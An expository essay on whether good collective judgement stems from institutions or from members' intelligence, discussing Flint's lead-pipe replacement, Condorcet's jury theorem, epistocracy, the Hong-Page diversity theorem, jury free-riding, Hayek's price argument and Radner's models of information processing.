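# Institutional competence and individual intelligence in collective judgement

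## What the question asks

Groups mostly use institutions to settle what is true and what they want. A court decides whether the defendant committed the crime, a council decides whether to raise taxes, and a journal's editors and referees decide which results other scientists may rely on. A market produces a price for wheat without anyone deciding it. Some of these judgements turn out well and others badly. One explanation is the intelligence of the members, and another is the rules under which they meet, report, vote and check one another.

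Economists, political theorists and philosophers of social science have long asked how much of the quality of a group's judgement comes from its institutions and how much from the intelligence of its members. This has recently become an engineering problem too, because people who build groups of AI systems must choose between improving the systems and improving how they are organised. The problem is hardest where information is hard to get and where members disagree about the aim as well as the means.

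### A town and its water

Suppose a town has century-old water mains. The pipes leak, some may contain lead, and the council must decide whether and how to rebuild the system. This example is a variation on a case that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama raised in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*.

Part of the decision is about what works, such as which pipe material suits the soil, or whether a new treatment plant would cost less over fifty years than patching the old one. A good engineer with the right data can answer these questions, and another engineer can check the answers.

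The data, however, are spread among people across the town. Residents know whose water runs brown after rain. The repair crew knows which valves on the official map do not exist. Suppliers know the lowest price they would accept for the contract and have reason to keep it secret. That price is private information, meaning that one party knows it and others can learn it only if that party reports it. The party may have a reason to misreport it.

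Residents also care about the size of the bill, jobs at the old plant, their children's health, and whether their own district gets its share. If most of the lead lies under the old centre, starting there would remove the most lead per dollar, while rotating the crews would give every district something each year. With a better survey of the pipes, the council would know what each plan costs, but it would still have to choose between them.

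### The terms

In *Institutions* (1991), the economist Douglass North defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction", and included taboos and customs as well as constitutions and property rights. North's 1993 Nobel lecture also lists enforcement. A narrower definition is more useful for questions about judgement, in which an institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that governs who may observe, report, decide, check and revise, and that remains when the people in those roles leave. In the town, for example, an outside laboratory tests the water every month, the chief engineer reports in open session, the council votes, and an auditor may reopen the accounts.

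*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) divides such rules by function. The division is for groups of AI agents, but it fits a town well enough. Some rules govern who may see and report what, such as whether the repair crew can file a defect directly or only through a manager. Some govern which reports count as evidence, such as whether a resident's photograph of brown water does. Others govern how the shared record changes (for instance, who strikes out the old entry once a crew has replaced a pipe) and in what form it reaches the people who decide.

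Individual intelligence is how well one reasoner, human or machine, draws conclusions and solves problems from the information it receives. An engineer uses it when she looks at pressure readings from forty points and works out where the main has cracked. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information", which leaves open where the information comes from. If nobody sends the engineer the readings, she is just as able but cannot find the crack.

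A collective judgement is a conclusion, about facts or about purposes, that a group adopts as its own and acts on. When the council resolves that the northern mains will not last ten years, and budgets accordingly, that is the town's judgement even if two councillors privately think the mains are fine. No one person needs to hold all the grounds for it. The chemist can defend the lead readings and the surveyor can defend the soil report, but neither could defend the other's evidence. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, calls this spreading of grounds across a community collective justification.

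Institutional competence is how well an institution turns what its members know and want into sound, usable and correctable collective judgements. Two towns with equally good engineers can differ in this competence. In one, the crews' notes go into a register that councillors can read, and when a cost estimate proves wrong, someone with the power to reopen the decision notices within the year. In the other, the notes never reach the councillors. The second town may still make the right decisions about its pipes by luck, but it has no way of finding out if they were wrong.

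A group's purposes and values are what it aims at and what it counts as better or worse, as distinct from facts about how to get there. For example, it is a fact that copper costs more than plastic, while giving the poorest district safe water first, even if everyone's bill goes up, is a purpose. The line is not always clean, since whether a bill is "affordable" involves both facts and values, but most of the arguments depend on being able to draw it roughly.

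### What information costs

Information costs are the time, effort and money needed to acquire, transmit, process and verify information. A more intelligent reasoner reduces the costs of some of these activities far more than others.

Flint, Michigan, faced a real version of the town's problem. In 2014 an emergency manager switched the city's water supply without the right corrosion controls, and lead from the pipes got into the water. The city began replacing the pipes in 2016. *ActiveRemediation* (2018), which describes a statistical method for finding them, reports that the main obstacle throughout was uncertainty about where they were. Federal rules required an inventory, but Flint had not kept one.

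Getting the information required digging. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) puts the price of a conventional excavation at $2,500 to $5,000, compared with $300 or less for a small hole made with water jets. Early on, crews dug where they expected lead, so their results misrepresented the rest of the city, and researchers had to ask for some cheap holes elsewhere to correct this.

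The next step was to process the information. The city had thousands of old cards and maps, many of them wrong and many only on paper. Volunteer computer scientists combined these records with the results of each dig to estimate the probability of lead at every address. In the last months of 2017, the crews found lead in more than 80 percent of their digs.

Then a national engineering firm, AECOM, took over, and the handover of information failed. The two teams never overlapped. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said his team had offered the full database of addresses, but AECOM's project manager said he had only a "heat map". Schwartz sent the manager five emails between January and May 2018 and got no reply.

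Verification also went wrong. The small holes missed some lead, so the mayor went back to full excavation. The project manager also thought residents would never trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe, and the city set out to dig up every active connection. In effect, it chose to pay for full excavation because it could not get people to accept less expensive predictions.

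By mid-December 2018 the new programme had explored 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567 of them, about 15 percent. The comparison came to light partly because the city was bound by a legal settlement with two outside organisations, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the American Civil Liberties Union, which asked Schwartz and his colleagues to analyse the contractor's data (Michigan Public, 2019). The state then said it would suspend payments, and the parties began negotiating a return to the model.

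At least part of the fall in the hit rate from 80 percent to 15 had causes other than incompetence. The earlier team had worked where lead was densest, and the city turned out to have fewer lead pipes than early estimates suggested. The administration also chose to spread the digging across wards, because it did not want to tell any councillor that there was no work in his or her ward. Between January and August 2018, according to Route Fifty, crews found lead at 46 of the 1,220 homes where they dug in the Second Ward and at 156 of 163 in the Fifth. This is a terrible allocation for removing lead quickly, but it is arguably defensible if the purpose is for every household to know what kind of pipe its water comes through. The hit rate can measure the programme's success only after someone has decided which purpose it serves.

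The intelligence supplied by the model directly reduced the work of processing information. It also reduced the cost of acquiring information, since good predictions meant fewer holes were dug unnecessarily. It didn't help with the unanswered emails. It may have made verification slightly harder, because few residents can judge a statistical model, though most can judge a hole in the ground.

### Three senses of "reducible"

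The claim that an institution's competence reduces to the intelligence of its members could mean any of three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim may be that members' ability *fixes* a group's performance, so that equally able members always make an equally able group. One can test this by keeping the people and changing the rules. If the same engineers and councillors do better once the crews can write to the register, then ability alone does not fix performance. The claim that it does is much stronger than what philosophers call ontological individualism, the thesis that facts about individuals settle all social facts. Facts about individuals include which rules people follow and whom they talk to, so one can accept the philosophers' thesis and still expect two equally able groups to perform very differently. Nearly everyone in that debate accepts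 the thesis, but Brian Epstein argues in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* that it is false unless one weakens it until it is equivalent to physicalism, the doctrine that everything is physical.

The claim may instead be about what best *explains* performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* treats this as one of several disputes between individualists and holists, and List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, offer a usable test. They grant that political events result from what individuals think and do, but hold that when a social regularity survives changes in the individuals, the explanation has to mention something above the individual level. Suppose the town's laboratory has caught every contamination for thirty years, under six chief chemists of varying talent, because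 a rule requires two people to take separate samples. Facts about each chemist would explain the individual catches, but not why the catches continued under all six. If the laboratory had begun missing contamination the week one gifted chemist retired, her ability would have been the better explanation.

Finally, the claim may be that more intelligence could replace the institution. This is called substitution: a more capable reasoner does directly what a rule used to do, and the rule then adds nothing. Han lists it among the ways an institution loses its advantage over a stronger model. Most of what people want to know about very capable AI is about substitution.

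The answers can easily differ. If a rule requires two clerks to add up every water bill separately, the same clerks make fewer mistakes than they would without it. Their ability therefore does not determine the result, yet billing software makes the rule pointless. If able people always ended up writing good rules for themselves, ability would determine performance, but the best explanation of the laboratory's record might still be the two-sample rule, which works under any chemist competent enough to follow it. A council may owe its good decisions to three shrewd members, whose ability then explains its record. Even so, a shrewder outsider might not be able to take the council's place, because residents who accept losing a vote may not accept instructions from an adviser they never chose.

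People easily confuse these senses. Evidence that better rules improved a group counts against the claim about fixing, but people then cite it as though it showed that no amount of intelligence could replace the rules. That is a claim about replacement and needs different evidence. People also make the opposite mistake. A strong model's success without a rule shows that the rule is replaceable for that task, but not why the group had been doing well before.

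### Three positions, and the single reasoner in AI research

One view is that good collective judgement depends mainly on the members' intelligence, so a group of able people or able machines will mostly judge well. A rival view is that institutions handle information in ways that no member can, however able, because the relevant knowledge is scattered and hard to collect and check. A third view is that institutions settle aims that no one can settle alone.

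In the water case, the first clearly applies to the engineering, the second to the knowledge scattered around town, and the third to the quarrel over who gets new pipes first. The dispute is over how far each applies beyond that.

AI research has mostly studied single reasoners. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) surveyed the definitions of artificial general intelligence then in use and criticised many of them as individualist, because researchers ascribed intelligence to the individual system and measured it by giving that system tasks to do alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was an exception, since he counted firms, academic communities and countries as ways of increasing intelligence.

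Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe an assumption they call the instrumentality thesis, which holds that intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goals one has and doesn't include judging which goals are worth having. A field that defines intelligence this way excludes questions of purpose from the start. The researchers would rather include them, and they side with a tradition from John Dewey to Elizabeth Anderson that treats democracy as a form of social intelligence.

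That survey describes the field as it stood in 2024, and practice has changed since. Engineers now run teams of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, often with tools and alongside other agents. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) compares teams modelled on Tang Chinese and US federal institutions. Research on general intelligence seems to have changed less. Bakshi still complains that the subject is left almost entirely to computer science, cognitive science and AI safety. Some people dissent, including the economist Glen Weyl. The Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* advertised his talk with the claim that the real superintelligences are already here, in the form of religions, corporations, markets and democracies.

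For anyone building a team of agents, the question is now whether to spend money on a stronger model or on better rules for routing, checking and recording the models' outputs. Han complains that designers tend to change the roles, debate format, voting, memory and model together, so when the results improve, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

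## The view that good collective judgement comes from intelligent members

On this view, a group judges well when its members are intelligent, and its rules matter less. The town's council would choose the right pipes if its engineers and councillors were able, and standing orders could not make up for it if they weren't. The best-known formal support for the view is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

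### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political writer, considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. He assumed that every member has the same probability of picking the correct option, and that this probability is above one half. He also assumed that the votes are independent, so learning that one member voted correctly gives no information about whether another did. Under these conditions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more times such a coin is tossed, the more likely it is to land on the correct side in most of the tosses.

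With three voters one can do the sum by hand. If p is 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who errs. So the majority is right with probability 0.648. For n voters, one adds up C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The results for larger groups are:

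| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.92 | above 0.99 |

The rule is the same throughout the table, so whether adding members improves or worsens the group's judgement depends on how accurate they are. If residents are wrong about water mains slightly more often than they are right, the town would do better to ask one resident at random than to hold a referendum. Greater accuracy can also make up for smaller numbers, since it takes nearly fifty voters with an accuracy of 0.6 to match eleven with an accuracy of 0.7.

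The table also contains some evidence for the other side. Eleven voters who are each 0.6 accurate beat a single voter who is 0.7 accurate, because counting votes makes the group more accurate than any of its members. A defender of the intelligence view can reply that majority rule is easy to use and available to everyone, so it cannot explain why some groups judge better than others that also use it.

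The theorem applies only where one option is correct by some standard outside the vote, and it is doubtful that the quarrel over whose pipes come first has such an option. The encyclopedia entry also rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because real voters share evidence and habits of thought and so do not vote independently.

### Ignorant voters and rule by the knowledgeable

According to an older argument about democracy, the "miracle of aggregation", ignorance does little damage because random errors cancel. Suppose a million people vote, 10,000 of them know which policy is better, and everyone else flips a coin. The coin-flippers will almost always split to within a few thousand votes, so the informed 10,000 will decide the result.

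The economist Bryan Caplan attacked this argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), arguing that voters' errors lean in one direction. In the example, if only 51 percent of the uninformed prefer the worse policy, it wins by 9,800 votes even though every informed voter opposes it. His evidence came mainly from a 1996 survey that asked economists and the general public the same questions about the American economy. The public was much more hostile to markets and foreign trade, for example. Caplan adjusted for income, job security and ideology to check whether the economists differed only because they were rich or right-wing, and most of the gap remained.

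This is a gap in beliefs, and economists' training could explain it. In later work with Stephen Miller, Caplan found that scores on a short vocabulary test, a rough measure of intelligence, predicted economist-like opinions at least as well as education did. This finding ties the argument more closely to intelligence, but the argument still relies on economists' opinions as the standard of truth, which critics of economics will not accept.

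Caplan's explanation of the errors gives the view less support. A single vote almost never changes an election, so a voter loses nothing by holding a comforting but mistaken belief. Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". The same person is more careful when choosing a mortgage. Since the person is equally intelligent in both cases, much of the difference in care comes from the rules that decide who is harmed by an error.

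In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent decisions from their government, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that has listened to the evidence. His reason is that governments impose decisions by force on people who did not choose them. If the electorate is not competent, he argues, a country should consider epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The forms he discusses include extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, and a council of experts that can veto laws but not make them.

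The extra votes have some mathematical support. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that when independent voters differ in accuracy, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A voter at 0.9 should then count for a little more than five voters at 0.6. But to use this rule, someone has to measure each voter's accuracy, which gives the people who write the test a good deal of power. Brennan's critics also point out that a test would favour groups who are already well off. María Pía Méndez argued in 2022 that a well-informed but homogeneous electorate would lack reliable information about how less informed citizens want policies carried out. *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* sets out this objection in a reply to her. A voter can know what copper pipes cost without knowing whether people in another ward would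 rather have their street dug up in July or in January.

AI could offer a less divisive route by raising everyone's ability. *Building Political Superintelligence* compares AI to the printing press, which made information more accessible, and argues that AI also makes information easier to find, analyse and understand. The essay cites a study by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that where American newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder. If better news does that much, an always-available adviser for every citizen might do far more. But the essay concedes that many political problems come from conflicts of values that no amount of intelligence can resolve, and it spends much of its length on who would control the advisers.

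### Garett Jones and the intelligence of nations

The economist Garett Jones applied the view to whole countries in *Hive Mind* (2015). People with higher test scores earn only modestly more than their neighbours, but countries with higher average scores are much richer. By Jones's estimate, the relation is about six times as strong between countries as between individuals, so a person gains more from living among people who score well than from scoring well.

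Jones thinks a person's ability also benefits other people. High scorers tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machines that other people work with. They may also cooperate more. Jones compared decades of experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He found more cooperation at universities whose students had higher entrance scores. Like Caplan, he also argues that better-informed voters choose better policies.

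The weakest part of the case is the data on national IQ. The best-known figures come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who had no usable tests for many countries and estimated their scores from those of neighbouring ones. Some of their other figures rest on small, unrepresentative samples. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average of about 80, compared with Lynn and Vanhanen's figure of below 70. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe.

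Jones also uses international school tests, which have better samples but don't establish the direction of causation. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many rich countries during the twentieth century, which is far too fast for genetic change. Schools, nutrition and public health probably caused much of this rise, and those depend on institutions. Economists still dispute how much human capital contributes to growth. Jones does give a reason to expect that correlations among individuals understate how much ability helps a group, since much of the benefit goes to other people.

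### Institutions as stored intelligence

An obvious objection to Jones is that rich countries succeed because they have good courts, central banks and schools. The reply is a regress argument, which attributes the quality of those institutions to the able people who design them, staff them and repair them when they fail. On this view, good institutions are just the lasting result of intelligence that people applied earlier.

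The town laboratory's rule that two people must draw separate samples depends on individual judgement at every stage. Some chemist presumably thought of it, perhaps after a mistake. Her successors need enough sense to follow it properly rather than fill both bottles at once to save a trip. If a new contaminant appears that the standard test cannot detect, both samples will come back clean, and somebody has to realise that the rule does not protect against it.

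This account is mostly plausible, but it supports the view less than it seems to. The intelligence stored in an institution's rules may be that of people long dead, so the ability of today's members does not determine how well the group performs. Two laboratories with equally good chemists will perform differently if only one of them inherited a useful rule. People also found some useful rules without understanding them, by trying many customs and keeping those that seemed to work.

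An individual's intelligence can also be traced back to institutions. The chemist who invented the rule learned chemistry at a university, from textbooks that referees had corrected, and she got the job through an examination. If the rule is stored intelligence, her intelligence could equally be called stored schooling, and the argument doesn't show why the tracing should stop at a person.

Capable reasoners do not automatically write good rules either. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which AI agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done. This was one informal experiment, and better agents might do better. The essay treats the failure as a problem of institutional design that people can solve. A defender of the regress argument would welcome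 that view, since solving the problem takes intelligence.

### Hong and Page's challenge

If a group's judgement depends on its members' ability, it should recruit the most able people it can find. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson compares this to a track coach picking the fastest runners for a relay team. Lu Hong and Scott Page challenged this view in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They argued that the best performers in a large pool tend to think alike, so a team of them gets stuck in the same places, while a random team does not. By diversity they meant differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained that these need not follow differences in race, gender or age.

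*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the mechanism with a small example, adapted here to two engineers. A town has four possible plans for its water system, A, B, C and D, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ada can turn plan A into B and plan C into D, but she cannot improve B. Bruno can only turn B into C. Averaged over the four starting points, Ada ends at 75 points and Bruno at about 69, so Ada is the better engineer. But if the town starts from plan A, Ada gets only as far as B, and so would ten copies of her, whereas with Bruno to turn B into C, she can reach D.

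The general theorem needs a good many assumptions:

- Everyone ranks the solutions in the same way, and there is a single best one.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse, and working on it twice achieves no more than working on it once.
- Each solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, but wherever the group is short of it, some solver in the pool can make an improvement.
- One solver has the highest average score.
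- Members take turns, each starting from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of every solver.

Under these conditions, at some group sizes, a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She asks the reader to imagine six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a "diverse" group that contains all six, who are guaranteed by assumption to find the best solution together. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty will almost certainly produce an "able" group made up of fifty copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. Real job applicants are not clones,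 and Thompson thought Page quite wrong to draw hiring advice from the theorem. She also found a counterexample to the published version, in which two solutions tie in value, but adding an assumption that rules out ties repairs the theorem.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which has held up better than the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), using a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100. A solver is a list of three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 12. It tries each step in turn, moves if the new point is higher, and stops when no step leads higher. Working in relay, nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, while the nine best individual solvers reached 92.53. The random group did better in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. The best solvers had mostly the same numbers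 on their lists, so adding more of them added few new steps.

Thompson credited the random group's success to randomness. In her own runs, groups built for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random group. But Hong and Page's measure of diversity counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, those groups beat the random ones. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) also credits diversity rather than randomness. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but grants that her discussion of randomness is valuable.

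Grim and colleagues made a more damaging objection, that the "best" solvers in the simulation are not experts. Because the heights are random, a solver whose list does well on one ring was lucky and has no advantage on the next. An engineer who has been right about the last twenty mains probably has skill that will help with the next one. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar in height, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of the best individuals did slightly better than random groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). The random groups did better again when the range of possible steps was much larger. So a town should probably give routine pipe repairs to its best engineers, and consult more widely about problems with many possible methods and no track record.

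Hélène Landemore used Hong and Page's result in *Democratic Reason* to argue that democracy is likely to decide better than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) objects that her argument relies heavily on their work. Romaniega thinks the argument fails and that the mathematics, properly applied, would favour a version of epistocracy. He proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity, using assumptions he considers more realistic, including no clones. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes more cautiously that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

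Even at its strongest, the result does not show that institutions matter more than members, because Bruno's skill belongs to an individual just as Ada's does. Hong and Page refute the policy of ranking people one at a time and hiring from the top. A defender of the intelligence view can give up that policy and choose members whose abilities complement one another.

The model also leaves out much of what institutions do. Everyone in it immediately sees whether a proposal is an improvement and agrees on what counts as one. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes an effective way of combining answers but doesn't specify what makes it effective. On a real council, Bruno has to convince people that C is better than B, and some of them may want B because it keeps the old plant open.

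### Equally able groups that perform differently

For some tasks, the members' average ability may be nearly all one needs to predict how well a group will do. *Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging* (2026), for example, found no credible evidence that the mix of members mattered beyond their average in spatial foraging, though this may not hold for problems that require varied knowledge.

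The same members can do better or worse depending on how they work together, which is a difficulty for this view. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, added misunderstandings to Hong and Page's model. Diverse teams still tended to win, but how much they gained depended partly on the search procedure, and a procedure that limited the damage from misunderstandings in one setting made it worse in another. This is only a simulation, but it isolates the problem, because when the members are the same, their ability cannot explain a difference between two procedures.

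A defender could answer that whoever chose the better procedure was more intelligent, and sometimes that will be true. But if the two teams are equally able and one was told to use the better procedure, the defender would have to look for the extra intelligence outside the team, because its own members' intelligence doesn't explain the difference.

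## The view that institutions do information work no member can do

People who hold the rival view explain the difference between two equally able teams by how they handle the difficulties of acquiring, transmitting, processing and verifying information. Over the last seventy years or so, economists have worked out, for each of these difficulties, why a group organised in the right way can do what its members could not do alone.

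### Paying to learn

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most voters have good reason to learn very little about politics, an idea now known as rational ignorance. Suppose the town puts its water plan to a referendum and 10,001 residents vote. Even if the other 10,000 votes are as evenly balanced as coin tosses, the chance that they tie, leaving one resident's vote to decide the result, is about 1 in 125. If the better plan is worth $500 to her, reading the engineers' report is worth at most $4, too little to justify an evening's work however clever she is. If each of the other voters has a 51 percent chance of favouring the same plan, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 900.

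The usual answer is to give the job to a few people whose votes are more likely to matter, such as councillors or jurors. Condorcet's theorem suggests making the panel as large as possible, but it assumes that the panel's size doesn't affect each member's accuracy. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, argues that it does, because each juror in a larger jury has less reason to pay attention when somebody else probably will.

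Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, give a numerical example of this. A juror who listens to the trial forms the right opinion with probability 0.75. Listening lowers her payoff by 0.1, on a scale where a correct verdict is worth 1 to every juror and a wrong one 0. Jurors who did not listen abstain, and the jury tosses a coin if the votes tie or nobody listened.

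A lone juror listens, since this raises the chance of a correct verdict from 0.5 to 0.75. With two jurors, a second listener adds nothing. If they agree, the verdict is what the first would have chosen anyway, and if they disagree, they toss a coin. So each wants to listen only if the other is likely not to. If both behave alike, they reach equilibrium when each listens with probability 0.6. The expected gain from listening is then the chance that the other is not listening (0.4) times the improvement in accuracy (0.25), which equals the effort of listening (0.1). Nobody listens with probability 0.16, so the verdict is right with probability 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.71, lower than the lone juror's 0.75. Accuracy keeps falling as the jury grows to twelve, although three jurors who all listened would have been right 84 percent of the time.

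This depends on debatable assumptions. Mukhopadhaya assumed that a jury in which no one listens gets a payoff of zero, rather than the half it would get by tossing a coin, and under that assumption accuracy peaks at three jurors. Bag and colleagues also found equilibria in which a few jurors listen and the rest rely on them, so extra jurors do no harm. *Secret ballots and costly information gathering* (Guha, 2018) shows that a social stigma on shirking can lead the whole jury to pay attention when an inattentive juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

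There is also some contrary experimental evidence. The psychologist and law professor Michael Saks showed a videotaped trial to groups of six and groups of twelve. According to Baker's *Larger Juries Serve Justice*, the larger groups recalled more of the evidence and reached more consistent decisions, though members of the smaller groups participated more equally. This doesn't refute the free-rider argument, because twelve people can recall more than six even if each listens a little less. But it does suggest that when jurors talk to each other, having more listeners can more than make up for each one's lower attention. Real jurors at a three-week fraud trial may pay less attention than volunteers watching a video.

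Other economists have asked how to design a committee when learning takes effort. In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, Persico (2004) notes that information is a public good, so members gather too little of it, and a voting rule must give them a reason to learn as well as combine what they know. He finds that requiring a large majority to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. In *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, Gerardi and Yariv (2004) find that the best committees are limited in size, and that the best procedure may make statistically poor use of members' information to keep them gathering it. In *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada allow a population to pay its committee members, and still find that the committee must be small to have the best chance of choosing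 correctly.

The oddest of these designs is in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao 2018). Under a fixed voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information. The ideal committee has one moderately biased member who in effect decides, while the others are all extremely opposed to her and supply the evidence. Presumably they work hard because only strong evidence would persuade her. Anyone choosing members one at a time for sound judgement would leave out these extreme members.

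More able jurors would do better because they would find the trial easier to follow. If the effort of listening were only 0.05 in the example, all three members of a three-person jury would be willing to listen, since the third listener adds about 0.09 to the chance of a correct verdict. But an eleventh listener adds only about 0.015, which is too little to justify the effort. When listening takes less effort, a group can grow larger before its members start to leave the work to each other, but unless listening takes no effort at all, they will still do so once the group is large enough.

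### Prices, channels and codes

The classic argument about transmission is Friedrich Hayek's case against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote that if someone knew all the resources, techniques and everyone's preferences, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. The difficulty is that nobody has all this knowledge.

Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge. But he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty steamers. In the town, it might be a plumber's knowledge of which yard has surplus copper pipe this week. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is lost when it is turned into statistics. To compile a statistic, a clerk must lump together things that differ in location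 and quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot, however, knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's solution is the price system, which he illustrates with tin. Suppose a tin mine closes, or a manufacturer finds a new use for tin. The few people who know about it bid more for tin, and the price rises. Everyone else who uses tin then has a reason to use less, and it doesn't matter to them which event caused the rise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, leading users of those materials to look for substitutes in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know why the price of tin rose. Nobody has to gather information about their circumstances in one place or order them to save tin.

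A price can do this because it is a coarse-graining, a public summary that leaves out nearly all the detail so that many people can act on it. It can also leave out things that matter. The price of copper pipe, for example, contains no information about lead in a child's blood unless someone who buys pipe has to pay for the harm.

Much of the communication within organisations uses words and forms instead of prices. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, argued in *The Limits of Organization* (1974) that the channels and codes for this communication are a kind of capital. Members spend years learning whom to tell and what the abbreviations mean. They can then pass on a great deal in a few words, but they cannot recover the investment if it turns out to be the wrong one. Suppose the town's crews record leaks with symbols devised decades ago, when nobody worried about lead. An outstanding new engineer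 could learn the symbols in a day and see that lead needs one, but she could not use it until the crews, the clerks and the councillors had learned it too.

Arrow's argument partly supports the institutional view because it explains why an established group can outperform a group of equally able strangers. It also explains why established groups miss things. They keep an old code because replacing it takes a lot of time and effort, and then fail to notice whatever the code has no word for.

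Hayek's man on the spot also has interests of his own, which may affect what he reports. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) models a firm whose divisions must each adapt to local conditions and coordinate with one another. The managers know their own conditions and favour their own divisions. The paper finds that as the need for coordination grows, managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters, so it can be best to leave the decisions with them even when coordination is extremely important.

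### Slow readers

Herbert Simon, who worked on public administration before he helped to found AI research, thought that people rarely look for the best option because they lack the time and computing power. Instead they satisfice, searching until they find something good enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. According to an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he used this idea to explain large institutions, arguing that people with such limits need arrangements that direct their attention and divide up complicated tasks.

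Simon also observed that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. Councillors who are sent every pressure reading from the waterworks will be worse off, even if the readings are accurate. An office that reads four hundred pages helps them if it passes on the two pages they need.

Roy Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) models the division of reading mathematically. It treats managers as processors of limited capacity, and measures an organisation's efficiency by how many managers it employs and how long it takes to act on what it receives. The simplest task is addition. Suppose 1,024 districts each report how much water they lost last month, and the water authority wants the total. One clerk has to do 1,023 additions, one after another. If 512 clerks each add one pair of reports, then 256 of them add the subtotals in pairs, and so on,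 they reach the total in ten rounds. They still do 1,023 additions between them, but many at the same time. A lone clerk would have to be about 100 times faster to finish as soon. With 1,048,576 reports and enough clerks to add every pair at once, the work takes twenty rounds, and a lone clerk would have to be more than 50,000 times faster.

The same method works for finding the worst leak, or for any operation where the grouping of the items doesn't matter. It works less well when one report changes how a reader should interpret another.

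Extra clerks cannot remove the delay altogether. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, calls this the iron law of delay. However many processors share the work, the time it takes increases with the size of the problem. He concludes that a large organisation cannot use all its information for every decision, so it has to let different people decide different things using different information. He estimates that more than a third of employees in American firms, and perhaps half, processed information or supported those who did.

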